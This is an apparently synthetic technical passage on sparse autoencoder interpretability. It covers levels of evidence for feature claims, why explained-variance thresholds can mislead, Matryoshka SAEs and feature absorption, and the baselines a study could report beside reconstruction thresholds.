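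The one-hot test is the simplest test of the third claim, but a negative offset can suppress a word that has a strong signal of its own. Adding the word to unrelated passages partly avoids this problem because it keeps the number of active words realistic.

The fourth claim is easy to confuse with a claim about the category. If "warfarin" shares its direction with nine other medical words, removing that direction removes the network's information about medicine in general. Any change in behavior would show that the network uses the topic, not that it uses the word. Testing the fourth claim can therefore provide evidence about the word only if the word has already passed the second test.

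### Six levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels:

- **L1, representation:** some decoder predicts the feature from the hidden state better than a chosen predictor that ignores the hidden state.
- **L2, accessibility:** a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε.
- **L3, identification:** a method finds the feature's direction from the activations.
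- **L4, functional substitution:** the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
- **L5, causal deployment:** changing the feature changes the model's behavior in the way claimed.
- **L6, mechanistic faithfulness:** an explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that researchers didn't use to construct it.

An R² threshold tests only L2. A word that scores 0.28 meets L1, because the network predicts it better than the word's average does, but it fails L2 for any tolerance below 0.72. Saying that the category can be read is an L1 claim about the category, or an L2 claim if the category's own score is high enough. Saying that the network uses the word is an L5 claim. A cosine threshold for latents tests L3.

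The other two claims have no level of their own. L2 uses the average error over the data, so a word can meet it entirely through its context. Suppose ten words always occur together and share one direction in a linear network. Each has an R² of 1, which satisfies L2 at any tolerance. But if one of them occurred alone, its output would be only 0.1, and the network would produce the same output vector for any of the other nine. Researchers can only detect this by testing the network on inputs that never occur in the data.

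A feature doesn't have to meet the levels in order. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the stated tolerance. For example, a layer that makes medical vocabulary more likely could use "warfarin" as evidence of the topic, even if no decoder could recover the word itself. A low R² is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a feature.

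A good match in direction is also weak evidence that a latent is useful. In Bal's synthetic experiment, 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, two of these latents were never active when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 were never active when theirs was. Changing such a latent can't control the feature, and a monitor that relied on it would never detect the feature.

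### Explained variance as a target

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the model's behavior depends on that direction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that high-variance directions can have little effect on behavior and that low-variance directions can have a large one.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a small component with a large effect in a non-public language model. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how changes in the activations affect the probability of producing that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these estimates over many contexts to get one direction per token. To get a vector for each concept, they asked the model about it and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a combination of 16 token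 directions and a remainder.

The combination typically accounted for 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. But when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. An SAE could therefore explain over 90% of such a vector's variance while missing the part that mattered most in this task.

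Some of this difference is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the token directions for their effect on the output. The method also relies on a linear approximation, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test SAE reconstructions for this component, so the result doesn't show that actual SAEs miss it.

Braun and colleagues (2024) found the reverse at one point in a language model, where the direction with the most variance affected the output only at the first position in the text. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. This direction may be another case of massive activations, which often occur on the first token.

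### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce feature absorption. They reconstruct their inputs slightly less accurately than a standard SAE but do better on several tests of individual concepts.

The main experiment trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The latents were divided into five nested groups: the first 2,048, the first 6,144, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each group had to reconstruct the activations by itself, and training minimized the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

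The earlier "holiday" and "Christmas" example shows why this helps. Suppose the first part of the dictionary contains only the "holiday" latent, and the whole dictionary contains both. With absorption, the whole dictionary reconstructs every passage exactly, but the "holiday" latent is inactive in the 10% of passages about Christmas. The first part misses both features in those passages, so its average error is 0.2. If the "holiday" latent stays active, the first part misses only "Christmas", and its average error is 0.1. Standard SAE training does not reward keeping the "holiday" latent active in this way.

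However, the nested loss doesn't eliminate hedging. In this example, the total error is lowest, at 0.084, when the "holiday" latent includes a 0.16 share of "Christmas". The share is 0.29 when the SAE has only one latent.

Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with a spelling task. They trained classifiers to detect a token's first letter from the activations, then checked how often the matching latents failed to activate on tokens that start with that letter. The SAEs compared in the table have an average of 40 active latents.

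| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAE would fail a threshold of 71% explained variance, while the SAE with nearly ten times as much absorption would pass. Matryoshka SAEs also did better when a classifier predicted a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from a single latent. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction gave about the same language model loss for both designs, at least with larger numbers of active latents.

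Some of Matryoshka's largest advantages over other designs were on two tests of whether removing latents affects one concept without affecting others. These results deserve less weight because Chanin (2026), whose audit Shi and colleagues cite, advises against both tests. On synthetic data, a dictionary of correct features with exactly the right values scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one of the tests. Chanin didn't examine the absorption measure, which covers only spelling.

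Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests with known features, but they recovered few of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee that another run will learn the same useful latents.

This case shows that a small advantage in reconstruction is a bad reason to prefer one dictionary over another. It doesn't suggest that poor reconstruction is desirable, because the difference in explained variance is only two percentage points.

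Delisle and Tan mention a similar result by Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who rescaled the activations so that they varied equally in every direction. SAEs trained on the rescaled activations were better at probing and worse at reconstruction.

### What to report beside a threshold

A study that uses a threshold could add five measurements to make the result easier to interpret. For the two-topic network, they would look like this:

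| Measurement | Value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | All twenty words at 0.28 | Any count of represented words depends on the threshold |
| Word frequency | Equal variance for all words | Frequency can't explain which words score badly |
| One-hot score | Output of 0.1 instead of 1 | Most of the reconstruction comes from context |
| PCA baseline | 0.28 | Projection onto shared directions fully accounts for the score |
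| Shuffled baseline | Average of 0.10, no topic clusters | The other 0.18 comes from correlations between words |

The full distribution of scores is the easiest to provide, because researchers must compute every score before applying a threshold. For the WikiText words, the distribution would show how far below 0.3 the poorly reconstructed ones fall.

Each score should come with the word's frequency or, for an SAE, how often the latent is active. It should also come with the number of independent passages, which determines how precise the score is.

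One-hot scores are most informative when compared with ordinary scores. If both are low, the swap test can show whether the hidden state still distinguishes the word from the others in its cluster.

For the PCA baseline, researchers would compute the principal components on the training data, keep as many as the network has hidden dimensions, and score each word on the validation data. If a word does much better in the network than in this baseline, something other than linear projection must be helping, such as the ReLU. A similar comparison works for whole SAEs, and Delisle and Tan made one with 64 principal components.

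The shuffled baseline described earlier for the WikiText words can't be used for a language model's features, because nobody has a list of them to shuffle. One substitute is to train an SAE on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing from text.

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used this kind of baseline for models trained on chess games, where the state of the board is known. They scored how well individual latents detected properties of the board, with a maximum score of 1. The best SAEs scored 0.48. SAEs trained on a random model scored 0.11, so most of the 0.48 reflects what the chess model had learned. But linear classifiers trained on the chess model's activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed much of the information in those activations.
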